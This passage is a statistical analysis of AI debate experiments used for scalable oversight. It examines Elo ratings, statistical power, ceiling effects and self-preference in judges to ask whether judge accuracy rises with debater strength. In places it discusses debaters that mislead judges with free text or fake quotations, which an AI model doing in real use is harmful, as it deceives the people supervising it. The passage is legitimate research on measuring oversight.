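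The table matters mainly for interpreting the negative results. A comparison of two debaters on Radhakrishnan's 500 questions would miss a real 4-point rise about half the time, so his flat trend and the rise at NYU could both come from the same small positive effect. The 2024 mathematics experiment would miss such a rise about six times out of seven. Its result is evidence against a large trend on those problems, but almost no evidence about a small one.

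Larger experiments are feasible. QuALITY's hard subset has 3,360 questions, although filters like those of Khan and colleagues would remove many of them. Having each of 20 debaters argue against itself on 980 questions would take 19,600 debates, fewer than the roughly 23,000 in the tournament that produced the Elo ratings. Because several questions can share a story, the number of questions needed could nearly double. More questions would make each point on the plot more precise, but a slope through five debaters would still depend heavily on which five the researchers chose.

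## Checking the Elo ratings and the spread of debaters

Researchers estimate debater strength, the horizontal axis of the strength plot, from win rates, so it has errors of its own. The slope also depends on how many debaters they compare, how far apart those debaters are in strength, and how closely related they are.

### Two sizes of Elo point

Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues both report Elo ratings, but their points differ in size. A constant in the Elo formula sets how many points correspond to a given win rate:

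expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−lead/scale))

Khan and colleagues used the chess value of 400 for the Elo scale, and Kenton and colleagues used 500. A 100-point lead therefore means a 64% win rate in the first paper and 61% in the second. Multiplying a rating gap from the second paper by 0.8 converts it to the first paper's points, and dividing a slope by 0.8 converts it to the first paper's scale. For example, a rise in judge accuracy of 2 percentage points per 100 Elo points on the 500 scale is a rise of 2.5 on the 400 scale, so comparing the two papers' slopes without converting them would understate the second paper's by a fifth.

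The papers also fitted the ratings differently. Khan and colleagues used squared error, which penalises a 10-point miss equally wherever it occurs. Kenton and colleagues used log-likelihood, which penalises the same miss more when the match is lopsided. For example, it penalises predicting 90% when the observed win rate is 80% over twice as heavily as predicting 55% when it is 45%. The choice matters little for Khan and colleagues, since most of their matches were close and each had hundreds of debates.

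Kenton and colleagues chose log-likelihood because it "handled low numbers of games better". If two debaters meet only six times, one with a 76% chance of winning each debate will win all six about one time in five. Taken alone, that result implies an infinite rating gap, and only the debater's results against other opponents keep its rating finite.

To get confidence intervals, Khan and colleagues resampled their data 1,000 times and Kenton and colleagues resampled theirs 500 times. The extra repetitions make the ends of the interval more stable, but only more debates can make the ratings more precise.

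### How precise the ratings are

Kenton and colleagues based their ratings on 512 cross-play debates, "with each dataset contributing an equal number". This is probably the total, since 512 divides evenly into 64 debates for each of the eight text tasks, and only one of the debater models could read the images used in the ninth task. Five debaters make ten pairs, so each pair would have met about six times per task. The paper gives no count per task or per pair, but its remark about low numbers of games is consistent with this estimate.

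If all the debaters are about equally strong and every pair meets equally often, the error in the gap between two ratings is approximately

standard error of a gap = (scale / 2.303) × √(2 / (k × n × p × (1 − p)))

where k is the number of debaters, n is the number of debates per pair and p is the win rate, here 50%. The formula counts both the debates between the two debaters and the indirect evidence from their other opponents. On the 500 scale it gives:

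| Ratings based on | Debates per pair | Standard error of a gap | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task | 6.4 | 109 points | ±213 |
| Three hidden-text tasks | 19.2 | 63 points | ±123 |
| Five closed tasks | 32 | 49 points | ±95 |
| All eight tasks | 51.2 | 38 points | ±75 |

These errors are close to the best case, because lopsided matches give less information about the gap in ratings. Ratings for a single task would be nearly useless. Kenton and colleagues sensibly plotted ratings by type of task, but even those could easily put two equally strong debaters 100 points apart. If 512 were instead the number of debates for each pair, every error in the table would be about a third as large.

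The separate ratings for arguing the correct and incorrect sides are even less certain, because they split the same debates among ten players instead of five. By the same kind of calculation, each debater's correct-side advantage has a standard error of at least 107 points on hidden-text tasks and 83 on closed tasks. Kenton and colleagues saw the advantage grow slightly with Elo on hidden-text tasks and saw no clear growth on closed tasks, but with errors this large, the difference between the two types of task could be due to chance.

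The ratings in Khan and colleagues' experiment are much more precise. Each match had 582 debates, so a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, or 14 Elo points. The 400-point gap between their weakest and strongest debaters, estimated from a chain of three matches, has a standard error of about 28 points.

The published win rates can also be used to check whether a single rating per debater describes the results. With GPT-4-Turbo judging, Claude 2.1 with 16 critiques beat single-attempt GPT-3.5-Turbo 86.5% of the time, which implies a lead of 323 Elo points. The same lead can be estimated independently by adding the gaps along a chain of matchups through single-attempt GPT-4-Turbo, single-attempt Claude 2.1 and best-of-16 GPT-3.5-Turbo. This gives 290 points. The 33-point difference is within the expected error, so this comparison shows no sign of a rock-paper-scissors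 pattern, which a single rating could not capture.

### How far apart the debaters are

Converting rating gaps back to win rates shows how much the debaters differed in strength. The first three rows use the ratings Khan and colleagues computed across their three judges.

| Weaker debater | Stronger debater | Gap on the 400 scale | Stronger one's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1, best-of-4 | GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-16 | 62 | 59% |
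| GPT-3.5-Turbo, best-of-16 | Claude 2.1, best-of-4 | 139 | 69% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, best-of-16 | GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-16 | 201 | 76% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, single attempt | GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-32 (GPT-4-Turbo judging) | 400 | 91% |
| Llama 3 8B before debate training | Llama 3 8B after it | 262 | 82% |

The last row comes from *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. When the two models debated each other, the trained one won 82.5% of the time, almost exactly the rate their ratings predict.

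Even so, that row is not quite comparable with the others, because Arnesen and colleagues counted wins differently. When two debaters have argued a question from both sides, Khan and colleagues average the two verdicts, so each debater gets half a win if the judge picks the correct answer both times. Arnesen and colleagues average the judge's confidence in each debater across the two debates and give a full win to the debater with the higher average.

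Suppose the judge picks the correct answer in both debates on 60 of 100 questions, so that each debater wins once. Of the remaining 40 questions, the stronger debater wins both debates on 30 and loses both on 10. Khan and colleagues' method would give it a win rate of 60%, a lead of 70 points. If the judge was also slightly more confident in the stronger debater on 50 of the 60 tied questions, Arnesen and colleagues' method would give it 80%, a lead of 241 points. The 262 points gained in training might therefore be considerably fewer under Khan and colleagues' method.

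The example also shows that debaters can differ in skill even when their Elo range is narrow. If the judge would reach the same verdict whoever was arguing, each debater wins half the debates when they swap sides. Suppose this happens on 70% of questions and the stronger debater wins 90% of the debates on the rest. Its overall win rate is then 62%, which gives it a lead of 85 Elo points, compared with 382 on the questions where the debate affects the verdict.

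In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, the judge chose the same side of a question in 84.5% of its verdicts on simultaneous debates, across all pairings of debaters and both assignments of sides. The same may have happened on Kenton and colleagues' closed tasks, where the debaters' ratings were close together and the judge could work out answers alone. If so, the ratings would reflect both the debaters' skill and how much the judge relied on them.

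### What narrow ranges and noisy ratings do to the slope

The standard error of a fitted slope is

standard error of slope = scatter / √(sum of squared distances from the average rating)

where scatter is the typical distance of the accuracies from the line. Halving the spread of the ratings doubles the error. In the next table the scatter is 2 percentage points, a plausible value for 400 questions, and the debaters are evenly spaced. The margins are in percentage points of accuracy per 100 Elo points.

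| Range of ratings | Strongest debater's win rate against the weakest | 95% margin, 5 debaters | 95% margin, 20 debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 64% | ±8.0 | ±3.1 |
| 200 points | 76% | ±4.0 | ±1.5 |
| 400 points | 91% | ±2.0 | ±0.8 |

Arnesen and colleagues found that judge accuracy rose four points over 262 Elo points, a slope of about 1.5 per 100. An experiment with five debaters would probably miss that slope even if their ratings covered 400 points. Only an experiment with 20 debaters and a wide range of ratings could detect it reliably, and the 20-debater column assumes that the debaters are unrelated.

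Errors in the ratings cause a different problem. They scatter the points sideways, which makes the debaters look more spread out than they are, and the fitted line becomes flatter:

expected slope = true slope × V / (V + E)

Here V is the variance of the true ratings and E is the variance of the rating errors. Suppose the five debaters in Kenton and colleagues' experiment were evenly spaced over 250 points on their scale. With 19 debates per pair on the hidden-text tasks, the fitted slope would on average be about 83% of the true one. With six debates per pair on a single task, it would be 62%. If the debaters covered only 125 points on the closed tasks, the fitted slope for those tasks would average about 67% of the true one, even with 32 debates per pair.

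The ratings could therefore explain some of the contrast between hidden-text and closed tasks. But if the true slopes are equal, flattening cannot explain all of it, because a clear trend reduced by a third is still a trend. Dividing a fitted slope by the fraction that remains after flattening corrects it on average, but also widens the confidence interval by the same factor, so it cannot make an unclear result clear. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, the correction would be only 1% or 2%.

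Noise flattens the slope only if errors on the two axes are unrelated. Khan and colleagues kept the errors unrelated by using separate questions for each axis. Arnesen and colleagues appear to have measured win rates and accuracy on the same 433 questions. A version of the model that happened to find the decisive passages for those questions would win more debates and make the judge more accurate, which would raise the slope. The effect is probably small with 433 questions, but measuring win rates on one half and accuracy on the other would remove it.

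### Too few independent debaters

If accuracy had nothing to do with strength, five debaters with different accuracies would rank in exactly the same order as their ratings once in 120 tries, because five items have 120 possible orders. A perfect match is therefore fairly strong evidence of a trend, but small departures from it weaken the evidence quickly. An order at most one neighbouring swap away from perfect would occur by chance 4% of the time, and one at most two swaps away 12% of the time. With three debaters, even a perfect match would occur by chance one time in six.

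More questions don't solve this. Debaters differ in ways other than strength, such as how they quote, how long their arguments are and how readily they concede, and these differences move judge accuracy up or down. The scatter in the slope formula therefore has two parts:

scatter = √(variance between equally strong debaters + variance from the sample of questions)

If equally strong debaters typically differ by 3 points in the judge accuracy they produce, and using 400 questions adds an error of 2.2 points, the total scatter is 3.7 points. Adding more questions could not reduce it below 3 points. Increasing the number of debaters from five to 20 over the same range of strength would shrink the margin of error on the slope by more than 60%, if the new debaters were unrelated to the old ones.

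In practice, the debaters usually are related. Khan and colleagues' 20 debaters came from four base models, the underlying language models before any sampling or rewriting, and they report that the base model was the best predictor of persuasiveness. Seven variants of GPT-4-Turbo share its knowledge, honesty training and style. If GPT-4-Turbo produces unusually clear debates for some reason unrelated to persuasiveness, all seven points move up together.

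The design effect from the previous section has a version for slopes. With seven, seven, five and one debaters per base model, it is

design effect = 1 + 5.2 × ρ(strength) × ρ(accuracy)

where the first ρ measures how alike the ratings are within a base model, and the second measures how alike the deviations from the line are. If the first is 0.8 and the second is 0.5, both invented values, the design effect is about 3.1. The 20 debaters would then carry as much information about the slope as six or seven unrelated ones. Ten base models with two variants each would carry as much as 14, for the same number of debates.

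Kenton and colleagues' five debaters came from four base models, since two were versions of Gemini Pro 1.5. If debater strength and judge accuracy were unrelated, four models would still rank in the same order on both one time in 24. Arnesen and colleagues used versions of a single base model saved at different stages of training, and neighbouring versions probably argue alike.

### The trend between models and the trend within one

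A slope through all the points mixes two questions: whether judges do better when a more capable model replaces a weaker one, and whether they do better when a given model becomes more persuasive. The second is closer to debate training, where the reward for winning changes one model. But GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo differ in much besides persuasiveness. For example, GPT-4-Turbo used fewer fake quotations than the other models in Khan and colleagues' debates.

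Evidence within a single model is weaker. Based on matches judged by GPT-4-Turbo, going from a single attempt to best-of-16 raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's Elo rating by 214 points, Claude 2.1's by about 109 and GPT-4-Turbo's by only about 75. Seven debaters evenly spaced over 75 points, with a scatter of 2 percentage points in judge accuracy, would give a margin of error on the slope of nearly 8 percentage points per 100 Elo. The GPT-4-Turbo debaters therefore provide almost no information about the slope within that model, although it was the most capable one.

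Arnesen and colleagues call the relationship in Khan and colleagues' results "ambiguous" for models at the level of GPT-4. Kenton and colleagues found that best-of-4 sampling appeared to raise the Elo rating of Gemini Pro 1.5 but did not significantly raise judge accuracy. They describe this as a mildly negative sign for debate training, because best-of-N is supposed to stand in for training.

The two QuALITY training experiments give the best evidence on whether judge accuracy rises as a single model becomes a stronger debater, because training can change one model's strength a lot. Accuracy rose with debater strength in the NYU experiment but showed no clear trend in the Anthropic one, so there is less support for a positive trend within a model than between models.

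Khan and colleagues also tried selecting arguments with GPT-4-Base, which was not trained to be a helpful assistant, instead of the judge model. Judge accuracy then rose less clearly with debater strength. However, they plotted the new accuracies against the old Elo ratings. Changing the selector may change a debater's strength, so the outdated ratings could partly explain the flatter trend.

Researchers could estimate both slopes together with a regression on individual verdicts:

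log-odds of a correct verdict = W × (debater's rating − its base model's average rating) + B × (base model's average rating) + question effect + base-model effect + debater effect + judge effect

The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)), and using it keeps predicted probabilities between 0% and 100%. W is the slope within a model and B is the slope between models. The question effect accounts for differences in difficulty, and a story effect could be added because Khan and colleagues allowed up to five questions per story. The base-model and debater effects let related debaters deviate from the line together, so the regression does not count them as independent evidence. The judge effect accounts for differences in judges' skill, and letting W and B vary by judge would test whether better judges gain more from strong debaters.

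Khan and colleagues' design would supply 48,000 verdicts, from 20 debaters, 400 questions, three judges and two answer orders. W could be fairly precise, at least for GPT-3.5-Turbo, but B would still have a wide interval because it would be estimated from only four base models. To account for errors in the ratings, researchers could resample whole cross-play questions, refit the ratings and rerun the regression each time.

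### Ratings depend on the judge

An Elo rating measures how well a debater persuades one particular judge. In Khan and colleagues' tournament, the same three GPT-4-Turbo debaters took the top three places whichever model judged. Rankings in the middle of the table varied more with the judge. Claude 2.1 with best-of-16 finished fourth with GPT-4-Turbo judging, seventh with Claude 2.1 and eighth with GPT-3.5-Turbo. GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-4 and eight critiques finished eighth, fifth and fourth with the same judges, respectively. Khan and colleagues suggest that best-of-N debaters did better with the GPT-4-Turbo judge because GPT-4-Turbo had also selected their arguments.

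Self-preference, the tendency of a model to favour text by itself or by related models, could be one cause of such differences. Khan and colleagues saw no clear sign of it, and their match results mostly support this. Across six matches against Claude 2.1 debaters, GPT-4-Turbo debaters won an average of 52.7% of the time with GPT-4-Turbo judging and 55.2% with Claude 2.1 judging. Self-preference would have made their win rate higher with GPT-4-Turbo judging.

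It is harder to tell whether the GPT-3.5-Turbo judge favours its own model. In all eight matches between a GPT-3.5-Turbo debater and one built on another model, this judge gave the GPT-3.5-Turbo debater a higher win rate than either other judge did. A poor judge would produce nearly the same pattern without any favouritism, because its verdicts are more random and pull every win rate towards 50%. Under the GPT-3.5-Turbo judge, the GPT-3.5-Turbo debater won more than half the time in only one of the eight matches, with 52.7% against single-attempt Claude 2.1, which is close enough to 50% to be chance.

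Kenton and colleagues suspected their Gemini judges of self-preference. This should affect judge accuracy less than the ratings, because in self-play both debaters come from the same model and any preference for its style cancels out. Self-preference therefore shifts a point along the rating axis without changing its accuracy.

If five debaters are rated 0, 50, 100, 150 and 200, and judge accuracy rises evenly from 70% with the weakest to 78% with the strongest, the slope is 4 percentage points per 100 Elo. If bias lowers the middle debater's rating from 100 to 0, the slope drops to about 3. Bias against a weak debater whose judge accuracy is also low would instead widen the range of ratings. Using a judge from a model family with no debaters in the tournament would avoid this bias, and averaging ratings from judges of several families would reduce it.

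Ratings from model judges may also differ from people's preferences. Khan and colleagues gave human judges 32 questions debated by two lower-rated debaters, Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16. Accuracy was lower than with the best GPT-4-Turbo debater, consistent with the trend. But the two lower-rated debaters gave very similar results. Their ratings differ by 139 points, more than twice the gap between Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo. Khan and colleagues conclude that people and language models are persuaded by different things. With 32 questions, a difference in accuracy of ten points or more could go undetected, so the result is weak evidence against the model-based ratings.

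### When debaters believe their side

A single rating also doesn't show how much more persuasive a debater is when it believes its side. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, from October 2025, reports this effect in all four of its debaters, o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers asked each model 300 questions, five times each, and took its most common answer to each question as its belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped those on which any model changed its answer, leaving 145.

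With Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge, o3 was the strongest debater overall, with a rating of 111, followed by Claude Sonnet 4 with 13. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash were rated below zero overall, and their ratings fell sharply when they argued against their beliefs.

This effect alone could produce a positive strength trend. Suppose truth has no persuasive advantage, but a debater gains 100 Elo points when it argues for the answer it believes. In self-play, both copies hold the same belief, so the copy defending the believed answer wins 64% of the time. If a weak debater believes the correct answer on 70% of questions, the judge would be right about 56% of the time. If a strong debater believes it on 95% of questions, the judge would be right about 63% of the time. Accuracy rises by seven points because the stronger model is right more often, even though the judge is no better at spotting falsehoods.

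Researchers can separate this effect from a real advantage of truth by recording each debater's own answer before the debate and estimating the slope only on questions where that answer is wrong. If belief explains the whole trend, judge accuracy on these questions should fall as debaters get better at arguing for their beliefs. Arnesen and colleagues' split between easier and harder questions was a rough version of this test, and its result favoured a real advantage. However, they used one model's preferences for every stage of training, and the trained debater may have preferred the correct answer on some of the harder questions.

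The October 2025 study also asked GPT-5 to compare arguments that a single model had written for and against its own belief. GPT-5 tended to rate the arguments against the model's belief as clearer and more relevant, even though those arguments did worse in debates. A high Elo rating therefore doesn't reliably show that another evaluator would rate a debater's arguments as better. Using ratings of argument quality instead of win rates could change both the order of debaters and the slope of the trend.

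## Checking whether accuracy had room to rise

Debater strength has no upper limit, but judge accuracy can't exceed 100% and usually levels off below that because judges make mistakes and some answer keys contain errors. Near that maximum, even much better debaters can add only a few percentage points, so the strength trend flattens. This flattening, called a ceiling effect, can hide a real trend.

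### How a maximum bends the line

Adding 100 Elo points to a debater's correct-side advantage raises expected judge accuracy from 50% to 64%, but only from 90% to 94% or from 95% to 97%.

Converting accuracy to log-odds removes the bend, because each 100 points of advantage adds 0.58 to the log-odds from any starting point. The judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* are an example.

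| Judge | Before | After | Gain in percentage points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 41.3% | 57.6% | 16.3 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 5.6 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 3.0 | 0.59 |

The human judges' accuracy rose by over five times as many percentage points as Gemini 3 Flash's, but the two gains are close in log-odds. The Gemini gain is uncertain because it amounts to six extra correct verdicts in 198 (p = 0.16 after adjustment for multiple tests).

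Converting accuracy to log-odds makes the trend straighter, but a rise is still harder to detect when the judge has few wrong verdicts left to correct. If the debaters argue different questions, detecting a rise from 75% to 79% takes about 1,730 questions per debater. Detecting the same rise in log-odds would take about 3,200 questions per debater for a judge who starts at 88% and rises to about 90%, and over 7,000 for one who starts at 95%.

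Wrong labels lower the maximum further. If a share e of the answer key is wrong and each question has two answers, then

measured accuracy = e + true accuracy × (1 − 2e)

With 5% of labels wrong, a perfect judge scores 95%, and a true rise from 90% to 94% is measured as a rise from 86% to 89.6%. Converting measured accuracy to log-odds doesn't fully correct for this, because measured accuracy levels off at 95% rather than 100%.

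### How much of the gap debate closes

An accuracy is easier to interpret next to two baselines: the judge's score with no help, and its score when it has the information that the debaters have. Khan and colleagues combine them in a measure from earlier work on supervising strong models with weak ones:

performance gap recovered = (protocol − unaided judge) / (informed judge − unaided judge)

The GPT-4-Turbo judge was right 48% of the time unaided, 75.6% after debates and 92.5% when it could read the story. Debate therefore added 27.6 of a possible 44.5 points, or 62%. Better debaters could still have added about 17 points, so accuracy in the main model-judged trend was not close to its maximum.

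Measuring the share of the gap recovered helps when comparing different judges or tasks. It doesn't remove a ceiling effect, because the baselines are fixed for one judge on one set of questions, so the trend keeps the same shape. The measure also becomes unstable when the baselines are close. If a judge scores 86% unaided and 90% informed, a two-point error in its accuracy after debate changes the share recovered by 50 percentage points.

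The informed score isn't a strict upper limit either. A debater can point to a passage that someone reading the whole story would overlook, so a judge could in principle do better with a debate than with the text.

### Human judges at 88%

Human judges came closer to the maximum. Khan and colleagues hired 30 people and kept 21, based on how well they agreed with one another and explained their verdicts. They didn't select for accuracy, because supervisors of a stronger model would have no answer key. These judges were right 88% of the time in debates and 78% in consultancies. People who saw only the question and the two answers scored 60%, though on 24 questions instead of the 47 in the main test.

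The paper compares debate's 88% accuracy with the 89% that Pang and colleagues report for people who had read the text. The 89% is a poor estimate of the maximum for these debates, so the one-point gap is weak evidence that accuracy had little room to rise. The 89% is the accuracy of a majority vote among three readers, choosing from four answers, on questions from 20 passages. The published averages imply that only about 160 of those questions were hard, which gives the figure a margin of error of about 5 points.

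The debates offered two answers instead of four. They also left out questions that any untimed reader had missed, so Khan and colleagues treat 89% as a lower bound on what informed people would score.

Two other results from the same trials suggest that the maximum accuracy is in the high nineties. Several people judged each question, and each person read a separately generated debate. Combining up to six verdicts per question, with more weight on confident ones, raised accuracy to between 95% and 98%. At 98%, the combined verdicts match the answer key on about 46 of the 47 questions, so few answers in the key can be wrong unless the judges and the original readers made the same mistakes.

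Khan and colleagues read every debate that a human judge had decided wrongly, and in 67% of them the honest debater had chosen its quotations badly. Judges misread the debate or missed key evidence in 25%, and in 26% quotations could not easily establish the correct answer (some debates had more than one problem). If better debaters fixed every error involving poor quotations, accuracy would rise by about 8 points, to 96%. That estimate is optimistic because better quotations alone might not have fixed the debates that had other problems. In log-odds, the 8-point rise is as large as a rise from 50% to 77%.

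Before the main test, the team ran smaller trials for five weeks with different models, instructions, word limits and amounts of optimisation. Accuracy in debates with a fixed transcript stayed between 86% and 92% across the trials and the main test, even though the first trial used single attempts from an older GPT-4 model and the main test used best-of-16 with GPT-4-Turbo. One might conclude that stronger debaters didn't help human judges.

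The trials can't support that conclusion. With GPT-4-Turbo judging, best-of-16 raised that model's Elo rating by only about 75 points over a single attempt. If human accuracy rose with Elo at the same log-odds rate as in the NYU training experiment, a 75-point gain would raise accuracy from 88% to 88.7%. Most trials had 16 questions, each used different questions, and an accuracy measured on 16 questions can be off by as much as 16 percentage points.

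### Weaker debaters with human judges

A larger difference in debater strength should have an easier effect to detect on judge accuracy. The debater in the main test was rated 141, while the human trial with weaker debaters used Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 (rated 79) and GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16 (rated −60). Khan and colleagues collected 519 judgements in this trial, including consultancies, on 32 questions.

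The paper plots both accuracies in a bar chart without giving the numbers, but it describes them as significantly worse than in the main test and lower than in any GPT-4 trial, so both were below 86%. Both models were also much less persuasive than GPT-4-Turbo as consultants. These results are the paper's only direct evidence that the strength trend holds for human judges.

The main test used a different set of 47 questions, which weakens the comparison. According to the paper, some variation between batches is expected, so part of the drop could come from harder questions. Inexperience is an unlikely cause, since this was the last of the ten human experiments.

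A ceiling effect can't explain why the two weaker debaters produced about the same judge accuracy, because it would compress accuracy differences among the strongest debaters. Here, accuracy differed visibly across the 62-point gap in strength at the top but not across the 139-point gap at the bottom. The small sample, or a difference between human and model judges, is a likelier cause.

With three debaters, each built on a different model, the result also can't show whether judge accuracy rises steadily with debater strength or in a single step between GPT-4-Turbo and the other two.

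### Judges who hardly need the debate

Accuracy can also be close to its maximum before the debate begins. Suppose a judge knows 80% of the answers and ignores the debaters on those questions. If stronger debaters raise its accuracy on the rest from 50% to 70%, its overall accuracy rises only from 90% to 94%, so a 20-point gain shows up as a 4-point one. Using log-odds corrects for only part of this, because the debate doesn't affect the judge's answers to most of the questions.

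This may help explain the unclear trend Kenton and colleagues found on closed tasks. It also fits Khan and colleagues' earlier failures when GPT-4 was both debater and judge with the same information. Without a debate, GPT-4 already scored above 70% on all ten benchmarks they used. Valentine thinks the transcript mostly added noise to the judge's decision, which did the most harm where the judge's unaided accuracy was very high.

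Judge accuracy had plenty of room to rise on GPQA, where GPT-4 scored below 40%, but the debaters lacked the knowledge to argue well. When one model plays every role, its debaters are often least useful on the questions where accuracy could rise most.

Using a weaker judge is one way to leave accuracy room to rise. *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates* (George, Reppert and Stuhlmüller, 2024) tested trained judges on MMLU-Pro questions. Debate helped GPT-3.5, but the results gave only weak support for debate when the judge was as capable as the debaters.

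Researchers can also measure the trend on just the questions that the judge gets wrong unaided. But a judge that guesses wrongly once will often guess correctly on a second try, so accuracy on these questions would rise even without a debate. Researchers can avoid this problem by using one set of unaided attempts to choose the questions and another to measure the baseline.

### A maximum or a trend that has stopped

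Arnesen and colleagues consider the strength trend in the Khan data ambiguous among GPT-4-level debaters. If it does flatten there, a ceiling effect is unlikely to be the reason. If accuracy follows an S-shaped curve between the GPT-4-Turbo judge's unaided 48% and its informed 92.5%, the curve is steepest at about 70% accuracy, and its slope at 75.6% is still 94% of that maximum.

A more likely explanation is that the debaters had nearly stopped improving, since best-of-32 was no stronger than best-of-16. Khan and colleagues suspect that sampling more randomly for best-of-32 made the candidate arguments too varied. If strength stops rising, accuracy will too, and the points on the plot will cluster instead of forming a flat line.

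The judge may also have its own, lower maximum accuracy. Asking GPT-4-Turbo for several verdicts on a debate and taking the majority added about 4 points to accuracy, and showing it a few solved examples added about 6. The debaters were the same in both cases, so some of the errors came from how the judge read the debates. Stronger debaters might not fix those errors.

Researchers could run the same debaters on harder questions to find out whether judge accuracy leveled off because it had reached the maximum the original questions allowed. If accuracy now differs among the strongest debaters, the original questions were too easy. If accuracy is still the same for these debaters despite having plenty of room to rise, and their Elo ratings are far apart, it has probably stopped increasing with debater strength.

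The judge's confidence is another check, because it can keep rising after the verdict is correct. This check would work best with well-calibrated judges. The human judges in Khan and colleagues' debates were somewhat underconfident, and the verdicts they gave with at least 75% confidence were right 94% of the time. GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident, and its confidence sometimes stayed above 98% even when swapping the order of the answers reversed its verdict. The fine-tuned judge that Arnesen and colleagues used would suit this check better.

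### Giving accuracy more room

A weaker judge leaves more room for accuracy to rise, and some evidence suggests that it makes the value of debate easier to see. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested a weakened mathematics judge and found that adding the solver's reply produced a solver nearly as accurate as the one trained with the normal judge and no reply. They attribute the benefit to the weaker judge having more to gain.

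A judge can also be too weak to use the debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the small open model Gemma-3-4B was right 72.3% of the time before reading debates and 47.5% afterwards. Its accuracy had almost 28 points of room to rise but fell to about chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* recommends checking its two conditions beforehand, which would also help researchers choose a judge to test the strength trend.

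For every judge, a study should report unaided and informed accuracy on the same questions as the debates. On hidden-text tasks, the informed baseline is easy to obtain by letting the judge read the article, as Kenton and colleagues do. Closed tasks have no article to reveal, but the debater's accuracy when it answers alone is a reasonable substitute for the informed baseline because it indicates how much the judge could learn from the debater.

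Human judges' accuracy has more room to rise on questions about which people hold mistaken beliefs, such as the COVID-19 claims that Rahman and colleagues gave to 68 judges. Across 448 debates, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%, while it fell slightly in consultancies. Mainstream and sceptical judges each gained about 7 percentage points from debate, and both groups were still about 30 points short of perfect accuracy.

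It is unclear how much of that better debaters could recover. Judges who began with a wrong answer switched to the right one 61.5% of the time if their initial confidence was low, but only 33.3% of the time if it was high. Stronger arguments might persuade more of the confident judges, or these judges' initial beliefs might keep accuracy well below 100% however strong the debaters are.

The experiment can't settle this because it didn't vary debater strength. Repeating it with a weaker and a stronger pair of debaters would test the trend in human judges who are about 70% accurate. At that accuracy, detecting a change as large in log-odds as a rise from 75% to 79% would take about 1,500 claims per debater, which is roughly half as many as at 88% but far more than the 121 in the original study.

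## Checking whether the trend survives changes to the protocol

A change to the protocol can make judges more or less accurate without affecting the strength trend. If an extra round lowers judge accuracy by three points whoever is debating, the line relating accuracy to debater strength moves down but keeps its slope. The slope changes only if the extra round has a different effect with strong debaters than with weak ones. Testing for this requires comparing several debaters of different strengths under each version of the protocol. Most published tests change the protocol for a single debater, so they measure average accuracy and give no direct evidence about the slope.

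### How researchers make debaters stronger

In the main experiment by Khan and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo both judged the debates and selected the arguments for best-of-N. They found a weaker trend when GPT-4-Base selected the arguments. This is one of the few results about the trend's slope, and it suggests that the trend may depend on using a selector with preferences similar to the judge's.

That conclusion is uncertain because the plot still uses the Elo ratings from the original selector. The team found that matching the selector to the judge produced the largest gains in both Elo and accuracy, so the mismatched debaters were probably weaker than their old ratings imply. In an invented example, if matched selection adds 80 Elo points and 4 points of accuracy, while mismatched selection adds 40 and 2, the true slope is 5 points per 100 Elo in both cases. Plotting the 2-point gain against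 the old 80 would give a slope of only 2.5 points per 100 Elo.

GPT-4-Base may also have been a poor selector for any judge. When the team tried to use it to measure confidence in verdicts, its position bias was so strong that it always predicted answer A.

Khan and colleagues reply that the mismatch doesn't undermine their claim, because accuracy rose with debater strength under all three of their judges, two of which were not the selector. But each judge's slope is fitted to all 20 debaters, and much of the difference in strength comes from the base models. Four of the debaters made only one attempt, so there was nothing to select from. The trend could therefore hold under a mismatched judge even if selection added nothing. The regression described earlier, with slopes that vary by judge, could test this.

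Kenton and colleagues found that Elo rose with best-of-4 but judge accuracy did not improve significantly. They selected arguments differently from Khan's team, which scored each argument separately against a stock reply, using the selector's probabilities. Kenton's team did not have access to these probabilities, so they asked Gemini Pro 1.5 to compare the four arguments directly and pick one. They chose this model, which was also the debater, because they expected it to be the strongest judge available. Gemini Pro 1.5 was also the judge in the main Elo comparison, so a mismatch between selector and judge cannot explain the lack of a significant gain in accuracy there.

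A simpler explanation is that the expected gain was tiny. In Khan's tournament, Claude 2.1 rated about 70 Elo points higher with best-of-4 than with a single attempt. At the slope from the NYU training experiment, 70 points would add about one percentage point of accuracy, which is far too small to detect with either team's samples. The result is therefore very weak evidence against a small positive slope.

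Jiang and colleagues varied best-of-N in disagreement resolution, their protocol in which the two models may change their minds. On 126 graduate-level science questions, judge accuracy was 67.5% with single attempts. With best-of-4, it was 70.6% when GPT-4o had the extra attempts and 66.7% when Claude Sonnet 4 had them. Each figure has a standard error of about 4 points, so the experiment shows no clear trend.

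### Quotations, length and rounds

Khan and colleagues also compared three formats, using GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 as the debater. The judge was least accurate when debaters could only argue, more accurate when they could argue and quote, and most accurate when they could only quote. Free text made it easier for the debater defending the wrong answer to mislead the judge. The team still allowed arguments because people find them more natural to read. Kenton and colleagues think this result suggests that verified quotations matter more than argument on QuALITY, and they doubt that people supervising very advanced AI would have a tool comparable to quote verification.

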